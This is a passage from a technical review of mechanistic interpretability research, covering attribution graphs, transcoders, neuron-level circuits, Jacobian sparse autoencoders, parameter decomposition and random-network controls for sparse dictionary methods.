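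The clearest example is the sum 36 + 59 in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. In the graph, one path handles the last digits. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 feed a feature for that combination, which promotes sums ending in 5. Other paths estimate the size of the answer, and combining them with the last-digit path gives 95.

Ameisen and colleagues tested this by reversing the sign of the features for the final 6. Haiku then output 98, which has the right size and the last digit of 9 + 9. Reversing the features for the final 9 gave 91, although 6 + 6 ends in 2. The graph correctly separated the last digit from the size, but it didn't reliably predict which digit would appear.

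More general tests gave similar results. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature. When the researchers changed the same features in the frozen stand-in and in the real model, the effects one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew over further layers. So attribution graphs are a good source of hypotheses about nearby steps but a poor one about long chains. According to the interpretability platform Neuronpedia, several groups have since rebuilt the method for open models.

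### What the dictionaries leave unexplained

The largest cross-layer transcoder for an 18-layer model had 10 million features, of which 88 were active on an average token. Its normalized reconstruction error was about 11.5%. A transcoder for Haiku, with 30 million features and 235 active per token, had an error of 21.7%.

These errors matter when the transcoder runs without correction. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLP layers of the 18-layer model and left out the error terms, the most likely next token matched the original model's in half of the cases. The test excluded easy tokens by using only those that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. In another example, Haiku refused a malware request written in scrambled capitals and misspellings. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and nobody could trace where the refusal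 came from.

Because attribution graphs freeze attention, they also don't show why the model attends to a particular word. For example, a model should continue the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph shows that the earlier "Sally" leads to this output, but not that attention picked out the word because it followed an earlier "Aunt", which is the whole mechanism. Similarly, the graph for a multiple-choice question shows that the model answers B because it has marked B as correct, but not how it found the correct answer.

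A larger dictionary also tends to split concepts into narrower ones, which researchers call feature splitting. Ameisen and colleagues wrote 12 prompts that Haiku continues with "during" and found no feature active on all of them. Individual features also became less general as the dictionary grew. In a related problem called feature absorption, narrow features activate in place of a general one on some inputs, so a general feature for U.S. cities may end up active for all of them except New York and Los Angeles.

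The researchers grouped related features by hand to make the diagrams readable, so the number of boxes in a diagram depends on their judgment and the size of the dictionary as well as on the model. Each diagram also describes only one prompt. When Ameisen and colleagues looked at the weights between features across all prompts, they found the interference weights described earlier. Many of the strongest connections joined features with no clear relation. Weighting connections by how often both features were active made more of them interpretable, but this can hide connections through which one feature keeps another switched off.

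### Reading neurons at the right point

Neurons need no dictionary and leave no reconstruction error. Arora and colleagues suspected that they had looked dense because earlier work read them at the wrong point. In the Llama 3.1 8B model, an MLP layer with input x computes

h = SiLU(W_gate · x) × (W_up · x)

m = W_down · h

where × multiplies the two lists entry by entry. The list h contains the activations of 14,336 neurons. The last matrix, called the down-projection, mixes them into the 4,096 coordinates of the output m. Earlier comparisons used the coordinates of m, so each "neuron" was a mixture of thousands of real ones.

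Arora and colleagues repeated the agreement test of Marks and colleagues on this much larger model. For each of the four kinds of sentence, they used 300 pairs to rank the units and 40 others to test the result. They kept the highest-ranked units, set all others of the same type to their average activation, and computed faithfulness and completeness. When they ranked units with integrated gradients, they found the 100-fold difference in circuit size between neurons and MLP outputs mentioned earlier. SAE features still did somewhat better than neurons.

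They then replaced integrated gradients as the ranking method, because it can be noisy in deep networks and here needs ten backward passes per ranking. The replacement, RelP (relevance patching), needs one. It treats each nonlinearity as multiplication by a constant, the factor by which it scaled its input on that prompt, and holds the attention weights and the normalization fixed.

The remaining step, the product of the two lists in the formula for h, needs a correction. Suppose a neuron multiplies 2 by 3 to get 6. The slope with respect to the 2 is 3, so its contribution is 2 × 3 = 6. The slope with respect to the 3 is 2, so its contribution is also 6. The two add up to 12, twice the actual activation, so RelP halves the slopes.

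With RelP, a circuit of about 200 neurons had near-perfect faithfulness and completeness, about as good as an SAE circuit of the same size. The model has 458,752 MLP neurons. In the count of 200, the same neuron at two different tokens counts as two.

| Units | Ranking method | Circuit needed |
|---|---|---|
| MLP outputs | Integrated gradients | About 100 times larger than with neurons |
| Neurons before the down-projection | Integrated gradients | Somewhat larger than with SAE features |
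| Neurons before the down-projection | RelP | About 200 neurons, similar to SAE features |

The model is the same in every row, so the differences come entirely from how the researchers measured it. The 100-fold gap between MLP outputs and neurons also appeared in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. In Llama, neurons kept their advantage over MLP outputs when the ranking used single sentences instead of pairs, and when the researchers set removed activations to zero.

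Ameisen and colleagues had found the opposite, that transcoders clearly beat neurons on every measure they tried. But they selected neurons by an activation cutoff, and a strongly active neuron may have no effect on the answer. Arora and colleagues object that nobody had run the same tracing method on plain neurons.

The two studies also used different tasks. Ameisen and colleagues wanted a small number of active units to reproduce the model's predictions on varied text. In the agreement test, the sentences in a pair differ only in whether a noun is singular or plural. The removed neurons are fixed at their average activation over similar sentences, and attention runs normally. The 200 neurons therefore only have to carry the singular-plural distinction, while the rest of the model still processes the sentence. Neurons could be a sparse basis for many such distinctions even if a model needs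 a very large number of neurons to handle general text.

### From Dallas to Austin

Arora and colleagues also traced a task that involves an intermediate step. They asked the chat version of the same model 50 questions, such as which city is the capital of the state containing Dallas. A model can reach the answer, "Austin", by first working out that Dallas is in Texas. A companion study to *Circuit Tracing* had found this intermediate step with cross-layer transcoders.

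The tracing method returned 257 neurons for the Dallas question, after the researchers excluded 12 others by hand. They then used automatically written descriptions of what activates each neuron to pick out 23 with particularly clear meanings. These fell into six groups: capitals, states, Dallas, Texas, saying a capital, and saying "Austin". The groups match those in the companion study, although that study used a different model and basis.

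To test the groups, they multiplied each group's activations by a factor between −4 and 4. Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capitals of other states, as it should if those neurons represent the intermediate answer. Scaling five of the six groups changed the model's top answer in the expected way, but scaling the group for states didn't change it.

One neuron in layer 23 responds to "is" in statements about state capitals. Changing its activation alone switched the model's answer from the capital to the state on most of the 50 questions. This is hard to reconcile with the view that individual neurons in language models are never meaningful.

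However, the researchers chose these 23 neurons because their descriptions fit the story, and the other 234 also had high attribution scores. Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and that the field needs better ways to group and describe neurons.

### When a small circuit flatters the model

Counting neurons also leaves out the connections between them. Arora and colleagues started with the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons for the agreement tasks, which have up to 500,000 possible edges per example. Their best method needed about 100,000 edges to exceed 80% faithfulness, or on the order of 100 per neuron, so the circuits are sparse in neurons but not very sparse in connections. For comparison, the quote-closing circuit in Gao and colleagues' sparse model had nine edges, although that model is much smaller and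 the task is different.

The faithfulness and completeness scores may also make small circuits look better than they are, because the effects of ablating different neurons can cancel out. In a comment on *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, the replication described in the previous section, a researcher suspected that this affects the recent work on neurons too, but hadn't verified it. Suppose some neurons raise the score of the right verb by 10 in total and others lower it by 6. If effects simply add up, a circuit that raises it by 4 has a perfect faithfulness of 1 and a perfect completeness of 0, yet it leaves out three quarters of what the neurons do.

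Arora and colleagues rank neurons individually, whereas the pruning method in the replication searched directly for a set with a low loss. Ranking leaves less room to exploit such cancellations, but it doesn't rule them out. The replication's author expects attribution graphs to be more faithful than pruned circuits for much the same reason, and asks for someone to check. Removing random subsets of the neurons outside the circuit, as the comment proposes, would test this directly. Faithfulness scores are also highly sensitive to seemingly minor details of the ablation, as Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) found in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*.

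A circuit averaged over many examples could also hide differences between the examples. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, checked this in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they took the 10% of units with the highest scores as that example's circuit. They then measured the share of each circuit's units that also appeared in the circuits of at least half the examples. The median share was 89% when the units were attention heads and whole MLP layers, but 4% when they were neurons.

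Ten percent of the neurons in these models is at least 22,900, so even 4% of a circuit is around a thousand neurons, and removing the recurring neurons generally damaged performance on the task. This is consistent with a shared core of neurons doing much of the computation, while many others make minor contributions that vary with the wording.

The neuron circuits were also specific to their tasks. Removing a task's own circuit reduced performance on that task far more than removing another task's circuit. When the units were attention heads and MLP layers, the two removals had almost the same effect, because the circuits shared most of their parts. Coarse units therefore give circuits that are stable but barely specific to a task.

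The low agreement between ranking methods is more worrying. Li and Subramani compared RelP with a version of integrated gradients on the same tasks. On average, only 16% of the neurons selected by at least one method were selected by both. Both methods can find neurons that matter, but if they mostly find different ones, neither list is the model's only circuit for the task.

### A basis chosen for its interactions

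SAEs and neuron circuits keep the number of active or important units small, and any sparsity in the connections is a by-product. The Local Interaction Basis of Bushnaq and colleagues aims at the connections directly. It allows at most as many features as a layer has dimensions and finds them as follows:

1. Collect a layer's activations on many inputs and find their principal components. Drop the directions in which the activations hardly vary, and rescale the rest so that all vary equally.
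2. Starting near the output and working backwards, compute the Jacobian, the table of slopes, from each layer to the next for every input.
3. Stack these Jacobians into one tall matrix and use its singular vectors as the new axes. Drop axes that have almost no effect on the next layer, and scale the others by the size of their effect.
4. Measure the interaction between each pair of features in adjacent layers with integrated gradients, averaged over the data. Then remove the weakest interactions for as long as the network still performs well.

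Because of the rescaling in step 1, the method doesn't treat a direction as important just because activations vary a lot along it. Suppose activations vary a lot along one direction that has no effect on the next layer, and vary little along another that affects it strongly. PCA ranks the first direction higher, while the Local Interaction Basis drops it and keeps the second.

The new basis improved modestly on PCA for modular addition, a task whose sparse solution is known. Across the attention layer, it needed fewer interactions than PCA to preserve accuracy in all five of the small transformers mentioned earlier. Across the MLP layer, it needed fewer in three networks and more in two. It had more features that follow a single wave than PCA did in only one of the five networks, where it had 13 and PCA had 5.

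The image classifiers gave the best result. In each layer, the basis contained one direction that distinguished animals from vehicles, while PCA spread this distinction over several. In the final layer, this direction separated the two almost as well as the whole network did, scoring 0.932 against 0.946 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The label "animal or vehicle" explained only 54% of the variance along the direction. Replacing the value along the direction with its average for the correct label raised accuracy on the ten classes from 47.6% to 54.6%, which suggests that at least part of the remaining variance was noise rather than a second meaning.

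On GPT2-small, the only readable features the method found were a few that track position in the text. One of the other features was highest on "Hawk" in the name of a graphics card and on surnames beginning with H, and lowest on "cos". These extremes did not explain its intermediate values. The dense connections across attention and MLP layers were no easier to interpret.

A high percentage of removable interactions is weak evidence that a basis is a good one. PCA also allowed the removal of 80 to 95% of the interactions, mentioned earlier, and the researchers call their threshold for the loss arbitrary. Even after 95% are removed, about 29,000 of the roughly 590,000 possible interactions between two sets of 768 directions remain.

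The result shows that PCA followed by this choice of singular vectors is not enough to make GPT2-small's computation readable. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that the method failed because it allows no more features than dimensions. We would expect such a failure if the model uses superposition.

Another possible reason would apply even if the features did fit into an ordinary basis. Suppose a layer has two independent features of equal variance, and the next layer copies both with equal strength. The Jacobian is then the identity matrix, so any pair of perpendicular axes is a valid set of singular vectors. The method can't distinguish the two features from their sum and difference, although only the features themselves give one connection each. This could happen often in a language model, where many features may matter about equally.

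### Training dictionaries to interact sparsely

Farnik and colleagues combined overcomplete dictionaries with a direct penalty on interactions. Their Jacobian SAEs come in pairs, one for the input x of an MLP layer and one for its output y. To see how the features connect, they rebuild the input from its active features, run the original MLP layer, and encode the result with the output SAE. If J is the Jacobian of this chain, training minimizes

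‖x − x̂‖² + ‖y − ŷ‖² + (λ/k²) · (sum of the absolute values of J)

With λ = 0, these are two ordinary SAEs. Farnik and colleagues motivate the extra term by comparing features to the arguments of a computer program. Nobody can reason about a function that takes 32,000 arguments, even if each one has a clear meaning.

With 32,000 features on each side, J has about a billion entries for every token. Computing it is still practical because each SAE allows only k = 32 active features per token, so only 32 × 32 = 1,024 entries can be nonzero, and for the MLP layers of older models there is a quick formula for them. In one test, training a pair of SAEs took 72 minutes, compared with 33 for a single ordinary SAE.

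In Pythia-410m, the penalty greatly reduced the number of large slopes. At a well-chosen λ, the SAEs reconstructed the activations almost as well as ordinary SAEs, and their features scored about as well on automatic interpretability tests. Stronger penalties made reconstruction worse, almost entirely on the output side.

A slope describes only the effect of small changes, so where the slope is zero, a larger change in the input could still have a large effect. To test this, Farnik and colleagues lowered input features by 1, a substantial change given their median activation of 2.5. In 97.7% of the pairs, the output feature changed by almost exactly the amount the slope predicted. So the entries of J are a good guide to the connections between active features, at least in these MLP layers.

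The most important test was a comparison with a model that had learned nothing. Farnik and colleagues replaced the weights of the model with random ones and trained both kinds of SAE on it. The Jacobians were much sparser for the trained model, even with ordinary SAEs. The penalty also helped much more there than on the random model. If the method could create sparse connections in any network, the two models should have given similar results. This is some of the best evidence that an ordinary language model has learned sparse interactions that a suitable basis can reveal. (Ordinary SAE features, by contrast, can look about as interpretable on a random transformer as on a trained one.)

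The size of the effect is less certain because the researchers counted slopes above fixed cutoffs, and that count falls whether connections become fewer or all become weaker. *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* treats Jacobian SAEs and sparse weights as two ways to make circuits sparse, but points out that only zero weights guarantee that there are no interference weights.

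So far, each pair of Jacobian SAEs covers one MLP layer, and the quick formula doesn't extend to the gated layers of most recent models. The penalty also applies to each token separately, so a feature could have only a few strong connections on any one token and still connect to hundreds of different features across a body of text. Farnik and colleagues looked at some of the strongest pairs and found them generally interpretable, but they considered interpreting such pairs properly a subtle problem and left it for later work.

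## Can the weights be split into sparse parts without choosing a basis for activations?

Sparse autoencoders and transcoders describe a network through its activations, and activations can have structure that the network never uses. In *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, Chughtai and Bushnaq (2025) argue that studying each layer's activations in isolation is likely to find patterns that explain the activations but are not the features the network computes with.

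Suppose a layer's activations represent the color and shape of one object, with ten possible colors and ten possible shapes. One dictionary has 20 directions, one for each color and one for each shape, and two are active at a time. Another has 100 directions, one for each combination, such as "red square", and one is active at a time. Training for sparsity favors the larger dictionary. But the next layer may use color and shape separately, and we can't tell from the activations alone which dictionary matches the computation.

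Some readers objected that we can change a feature and see whether the output changes. Chughtai and Bushnaq replied that this test shows whether a direction has an effect, but doesn't distinguish the model's own feature from a direction close to it. Another reader thought that a dictionary with a direction for "red square" would be useful even if the model computes with "red" and "square" separately, because it shows which concepts the model represents. Chughtai and Bushnaq answered that the neurons already contain all this information in some form, and that the whole task is to work out which form the model uses. They agreed that their argument isn't conclusive.

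Transcoders use more of the network's structure, but they have a similar problem. Suppose the data lie along a complicated curve in a plane, and a layer only rotates the plane. A transcoder for that layer would describe the curve piece by piece, although the layer's weights contain nothing about it. Parameter decomposition is meant to avoid this by splitting the weights directly.

### Parts that read one direction and write another

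The basic unit is a matrix of rank one, which reads a single direction of its input and writes a single direction of its output. If v is the direction it reads and u the direction it writes, the matrix is uvᵀ. A weight matrix W becomes a sum of such parts:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Take the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), which is diag(3, 1) in rotated coordinates. It is the sum of two rank-one parts:

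- rows (1.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 1.5)
- rows (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5)

For the input (1, 1), the first part gives the whole output, (3, 3), and the second gives zero. For (1, −1), only the second part contributes to the output. If the layer only receives multiples of these two inputs, it needs one part at a time, although neither part has any zero entries. Rotating the coordinates changes the numbers in each part but not how many parts an input needs, so this kind of sparsity doesn't depend on the choice of basis for the activations.

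The sparsest split depends on the data. If the layer received only multiples of (1, 0) and (0, 1), the sparsest split would have one part for each column of the matrix instead. Parameter decomposition therefore still depends on the data, but its parts must add up to the weights, a condition that a dictionary of activations doesn't have to meet.

The matrix can be split into more parts than its rank, which is the smallest number of rank-one parts that could add up to it. This allows for superposition. The matrix that stores the pentagon's five features in two dimensions has rank 2. Its singular value decomposition has two parts, and most features need both. Splitting the matrix into its five columns gives each feature its own part.

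### Which parts does an input need?

The most recent version of the method is adversarial parameter decomposition, which Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. A second network, the selector, looks at the model's activations and gives every part an importance g between 0 and 1 at each token. A part with an importance of 1 has to stay. A part with an importance of 0 should be removable, completely or partly. To check this, training multiplies each part by a mask

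m = g + (1 − g) · r

where r can be any number between 0 and 1. If g is 1, the mask is always 1. If g is 0.4, the mask lies between 0.4 and 1. The model then runs with the masked parts in place of its weights, and its predictions should stay the same whatever the values of r.

The method has four aims, which its loss function turns into penalties:

1. The parts should add up to the original weights. A leftover matrix, equal to W minus the sum of the parts, makes the total exact, and a penalty on its squared entries keeps it small.
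2. Few parts should matter on any one input (minimality). The penalty is the sum of gᵖ over all parts. During training, p falls from 2 to 0.4, which brings the penalty closer to a simple count of the parts that matter.
3. The important parts should be enough, whatever happens to the others (mechanistic faithfulness). Two terms measure how far the masked model's predictions move from the original's. One uses random values of r, and the other uses values that an adversary picks to do as much damage as possible.
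4. Each part should be simple. The method restricts parts to rank one and adds a penalty on parts that matter often.

The last penalty is necessary because one rank-one matrix can do two unrelated jobs. Suppose a part matters at 500 of 1,000 tokens, 250 for each job. Splitting it in two leaves the minimality penalty unchanged. The last penalty multiplies each part's total importance s by log₂(1 + s). That gives about 4,480 for the single part and 3,990 for the two separate parts combined, so training favors the split.

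### Why not remove all the spare parts at once?

A simpler test would be to remove all the supposedly unneeded parts together and check that the output stays the same. As with pruned circuits, parts that cancel can pass this test even though they matter. If two parts add 5 and −5 to an output, removing both changes nothing, but removing only one shifts the output by 5, so both are important under the stricter test.

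Even a lookup table that has nothing to do with the network would pass the simple test. For every text in the training data, we could invent a part that produces the right output for that text, and declare it important only for that text. We could then add one last part, declared never important, to make the sum equal the original weights. Every input would need only one part, and the output would be perfect. The scheme fails if the output must also stay correct when any of the other parts are left on, because those parts disturb it.

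The strict test also lets us combine explanations of single inputs. If parts 1 and 2 are enough for one sentence and parts 2 and 3 for another, parts 1, 2 and 3 should be enough for both.

### From attributions to adversaries

Braun and colleagues published the first method of this kind, attribution-based parameter decomposition, in 2025. Each of its parts was as large as the whole network, so a thousand parts took a thousand times the network's memory. The method used gradients to estimate which parts mattered, but gradients often predict poorly what happens when a part is removed. It also kept a fixed number of parts for each input, and the researchers had to choose that number in advance.

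In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) replaced these with rank-one parts, learned importances and random masks. A rank-one part of a 768 by 3,072 matrix can be stored as 3,840 numbers instead of 2.4 million.

Tests of the method used small networks whose structure was known or could be guessed. For the network with five features in two dimensions, the method had 20 parts available. Five of them pointed in the same directions as the matrix's five columns, with a cosine similarity of 1.000, and the other 15 were negligibly small. The five parts were also almost exactly the right length, while those from the attribution-based method had been about 10% too short.

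A harder version of this network had an extra matrix in the middle that passed on the two dimensions unchanged. This matrix can't be split into five parts that each pass on their own feature at full strength, because those parts would add up to 2.5 times the original matrix. The stochastic method found two parts, the fewest possible, while the attribution-based method failed on this network. A transcoder's features don't have to add up to the original matrix, so it could keep splitting the step into ever narrower features.

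The result was less clear for a network that approximates 100 functions with 50 neurons. The stochastic method split the matrix leading into the neurons into 100 parts, one for each function. It split the matrix leading out of them into 50 parts, but many of these were active even when the input involved only one function, so they behaved like one large part. The attribution-based method had split the second matrix into 100 parts. Bushnaq and colleagues think this older method was wrong because it used a badly chosen number of active parts. But they didn't know beforehand which answer to expect, so the disagreement doesn't show which method is better. The network's apparent computation in superposition also later turned out to depend on noise in the setup.

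When the penalty on importance was too strong, the stochastic method also split the second matrix into about 100 parts, and its reconstruction got worse. This earlier version allowed masks to fall below zero. Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) report that preventing this largely eliminates the false splitting.

Random masks proved too weak for language models because they rarely produce the most damaging combinations. Suppose 100 spare parts each add 0.1 or −0.1 to an output, with equal numbers of both. Random masks typically shift the output by about 0.3. An adversary that keeps all the positive parts and removes all the negative ones shifts it by 5. The 2026 method therefore includes an adversary that adjusts the masks by gradient ascent, with three ascent steps per training step.

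The same example shows why requiring a decomposition to withstand every adversarial attack would be too strict. In a network in superposition, an adversary could keep only the interference of one sign and break a decomposition that we would otherwise accept. The researchers therefore evaluate the method with an adversary that must choose one set of values for a whole batch of texts, so that it has to find faults that recur.

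### A language model in 9,972 parts

In 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues applied the adversarial method to a transformer with four layers and 67 million parameters, trained in the ordinary way on a large collection of text. They split all 24 attention and MLP matrices, but not the embeddings. The method allowed up to 38,912 parts, of which 9,972 had more than a negligible average importance. An average token position used 205 parts, or 2.1% of those 9,972. That is about 9 parts per matrix, and each matrix can have a rank of up to 768.

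Many parts have recognizable roles, and some act across several attention heads. In the second layer, one query part and one key part make heads attend to recent tokens. Removing the query part greatly reduced this attention in every head where it had been strong. Someone who studied the heads separately could have mistaken this one mechanism for several. Both parts matter at more than 96% of tokens, so the method doesn't force every part to matter at only a few tokens.

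The table shows how well the model predicts text with different parts switched on. The last column gives the share of its original training that the model needed to predict text equally well.

| Parts left on | Loss | Share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts, without the leftover matrix | 2.72 | 82% |
| Important parts, with the others removed by random amounts | 2.84 | 27% |
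| Important parts only | 2.94 | 12% |

So the model is noticeably weaker with only the important parts. The other parts also matter more than their label suggests, because keeping random amounts of them lowers the loss by 0.10 compared with removing them all.

The live parts also don't account for all of the weights. One query matrix has only 15 live parts, and 15 rank-one parts can't add up to a 768 by 768 matrix of full rank. The rest of the matrix must be in parts that the method treats as almost never needed, or in the leftover.

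### What the adversary can still break

The decomposition withstands a short adversarial attack but fails under a longer one. The divergence between the masked model's predictions and the original model's, which is zero if the predictions are identical, was 0.83 after 20 steps of adversarial optimization, 3.8 after 80, 25 after 160 and 40 after 320. Setting all of the split matrices to zero gives a divergence of about 67.

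The adversary can fully remove only parts that the selector considered unimportant, so these parts can still break the model in the wrong combination. Bushnaq and colleagues don't want complete robustness, for the reason given above, but expect much more to be achievable. They have no firm answer to how much robustness is enough, but they suggest asking which removals someone might make in practice when studying or editing the model, and requiring the decomposition to survive those.

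The adversary makes a large difference when researchers look for the parts behind a single prediction. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. The researchers first looked for a small set of parts that would still predict "her" with all the others turned off, and found six that form two paths. One path carries information about gender from "princess", and the other detects a verb that a pronoun may follow.

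With only these six parts on, the probability of "her" rose to 0.895, higher than in the original model. With adversarial masks on the other parts, the probability fell below 0.0005. The six parts can produce the answer, but they don't suppress the parts of the model that favor other words.

When the search included an adversary, it kept 150 parts, and the probability under attack was 0.443. The replication of sparse training found the same weakness in pruned circuits, but the model here is an ordinary dense one.

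A test with brackets suggests that the adversarial version matches the real model more closely. After the symbols "<u,v", the model gives ">" a probability of 0.547. Removing a few attention parts from the real model lowered this to 0.015. When the researchers removed the same parts from their 158-part circuit and switched off everything outside it, the probability stayed near 1. With adversarial masks, it fell to 0.021, close to the real model's result.

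The circuits that remain are hardly small enough to understand. One prediction after three words used 150 parts, and the researchers traced only the strongest paths.

### Do other methods and other runs agree?

In an initial comparison with all four MLP layers replaced, adversarial decomposition gave a lower loss than transcoders for the same number of active units, under three ways of counting units. The comparison was uneven because the transcoders were trained to match each layer's output, while adversarial decomposition was trained to match the model's final predictions.

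When the researchers trained transcoders to match the final predictions too, the decomposition's advantage disappeared. The best transcoders raised the loss by 0.18, while the decomposition raised it by between 0.32 and 0.42.

However, some of those transcoders had been trained with every layer receiving the original model's activations, and they raised the loss by 2.9 to 3.5 when each layer instead received the errors of the layers before it. The increase in loss from the decomposition stayed within one range in both conditions, and also when the researchers replaced one layer at a time. The decomposition seems to depend less on its training conditions, although it isn't the most accurate description in any of them.

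Also encouragingly, the method doesn't use more parts when more are available. The researchers varied the number available from half to four times the usual number, and in every case about 6,500 to 7,000 were active at least once per million tokens. Transcoders, by contrast, used nearly all their features, and larger ones often split a smaller one's features into several.

Runs with different random starts agree less well. When we match each part with the most similar part from another run, the average cosine similarity is 0.28, compared with 0.01 for untrained parts and 1 for a perfect match. The directions that parts read and write agree somewhat better when compared separately, at about 0.5. Transcoders trained in the usual way reach 0.81 on a similar measure.

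Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have many equally valid decompositions. If so, we can't say that the network contains a particular part just because one run found it.

### Is the sparsity in the model?

The decomposition was trained for sparsity, although the language model was not. The researchers assumed that a network doesn't use all its mechanisms on every input, and they restricted each part to rank one. They also chose how strongly to penalize importance. A stronger penalty would have given fewer parts per token but worse predictions, so the figure of 205 partly reflects their choice.

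Using few parts on a single input is also easy. For any input x, the rank-one matrix (Wx)xᵀ/‖x‖² gives the same output as W. If every token could have its own part, each weight matrix would need only one part per token. The result is interesting because the same 9,972 parts have to work for all the text, and the model has to keep working under many combinations of the parts not used on a given input.

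Another reason for caution is that the selector could do some of the computation itself, by choosing parts whose combination happens to give the right output. It has eight layers and, going by its dimensions, about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model it describes. It also takes all of the model's activations as input, including those at later tokens. The random and adversarial masks make this harder, because the parts the selector leaves out may stay partly on, but the masks only cover the combinations used in training.

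However, the method can also find that a computation is dense. In the toy network with 50 neurons, it treated the second matrix as one large part, and in the language model it found parts that matter at almost every token. If most directions in the language model's weights had been necessary all the time, penalizing importance could not have made them removable without raising the loss much more.

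The result is therefore moderate evidence that an ordinary language model uses only a small share of its weights' directions on any one token. The evidence would be stronger if the same method found much less sparsity in a network with random weights. Farnik and colleagues made this comparison for their dictionaries.

Having few active parts doesn't guarantee sparse interactions between them, either. Any number of parts of an MLP layer's first matrix can influence the same neuron's nonlinearity. Preliminary measurements by Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that these interactions are simpler than they could be. Their diagrams show how strongly one part influences another on a given prompt, but not the function that connects the two parts, so no one could run the diagrams in place of the model.

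### Sparse parts that are always on

Sparse weight decomposition, described earlier as a way to get small circuits from a dense model, also splits each matrix into rank-one parts. Yan and colleagues limit the number of connections each part has, rather than the number of parts an input needs, and every part stays active for every input.

To find the parts, they record some of the model's activations h and look for matrices A and B that minimize the average of

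‖hW − hAB‖²

with a fixed total number of nonzero entries. Each column of A, together with the matching row of B, is one part. This needs no selector. A version without any data simply makes AB as close to W as possible.

Unlike adversarial decomposition, this method depends on the choice of basis. The two parts of the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) have no zeros, so they would count as dense here. After the rotation that turns the matrix into diag(3, 1), the same parts have one nonzero entry each. In an MLP matrix, the architecture fixes the coordinates on the neuron side, but we can freely rotate the residual stream on the other side. A dense result might therefore only mean that the residual stream's coordinates were poorly chosen.

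The method takes much less compute, though, and works on larger models. Yan and colleagues replaced one MLP matrix at a time in models as large as Qwen3.5-27B, which has about 400 times as many parameters as the model Bushnaq and colleagues split. They compared replacements only when the models' losses differed by at most 0.001. Sparse weight decomposition used less than 1% as much data as competing methods and typically needed fewer connections for a circuit of the same quality.

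The original version of adversarial decomposition never got close enough to the dense model's loss to be included in this comparison, so the researchers used a variant. It kept the selector but learned to reproduce the matrix's outputs rather than the model's predictions. Counting connections also favors the researchers' own method, because a single dense part of a 768 by 3,072 matrix already has 3,840 connections.

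## How can sparsity in the network be told from sparsity added by the method?

A method that rewards sparsity will give a sparse description of almost anything. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained eight SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 Small with the same sparsity penalty. The smallest had 768 features, of which about 35 were active on an average token. The largest had 128 times as many features (98,304), but only about 44 were active. Many newer SAEs keep only the k largest activations, so researchers set the number of active features directly. A small number of active features therefore reflects the method at least as much as the model.

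Controls give better evidence. Researchers can run the same method on an untrained network, rerun it from a different random start, or test it on a network whose parts they already know.

### Networks that have learned nothing

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They then replaced the models' weights with random numbers of the same average size and spread, and trained SAEs on the randomized models.

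They scored the SAEs by automated interpretability. A language model reads passages in which a feature is active and writes a description of it. Using only that description, a language model then judges whether the words highlighted in other passages activate the feature. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

In the smallest model, the random versions scored lower than the trained ones, but the gap narrowed as models grew, and in the largest the scores overlapped. The only control that scored near chance gave each word a new random vector every time the word appeared, so nothing in the input was consistent.

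Features from the random networks show how this can happen. One was active on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". Another, in a model that had not begun training, was active on "trainers", whether the word meant people or shoes. A word always enters the network as the same vector, and even random layers preserve traces of that vector. An SAE can pick up these traces as a feature, and a description that names the word predicts well when the feature is active.

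Random layers also preserve any sparsity in their input. If an activation is a sum of three directions, multiplying it by any matrix W gives the sum of those three directions, each multiplied by W. In small experiments, random layers with a nonlinearity seemed to add sparsity, since their outputs were fairly easy to code sparsely even when the inputs were pure noise. Heap and colleagues leave open which of these effects matters more in random transformers.

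Features in later layers of the trained models were active on a wider variety of words, and some still had accurate descriptions, while features in the random models were active on only one word or a few. The average score hides this difference, so Heap and colleagues recommend random baselines as a routine check, along with measures of how abstract features are, but they don't conclude that SAEs fail on trained models. The average score is also insensitive to the quality of the SAE, and stayed about the same for SAEs with too few features to reconstruct the activations well.

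The readable features that SAEs find in a random network may correctly describe sparse structure that the network passes on from language. If so, readable features aren't evidence that a network has learned a sparse algorithm. Some other measures do distinguish trained networks from random ones. For example, interactions between features were much sparser in Farnik and colleagues' trained model than in their random one.

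### Running the method again

If a model computes with one particular set of features, two runs of the same method should find that set. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. They paired the features of two SAEs to maximize overall similarity, once by the directions the features read and once by the directions they write. A feature counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both.

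In Pythia-160M, two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) shared 42% of their 32,768 features, although they were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. In Llama 3 8B, SAEs with 131,000 features shared only 30%. Across nine runs on Pythia-160M, about 35% of an SAE's features appeared in no other run.

Some of the features that didn't recur looked meaningful. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of U.S. Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865. The feature matched to it in the other run had a similarity of 0.10 and responded to fragments of words. So a feature with a clear description may not appear again in another run.

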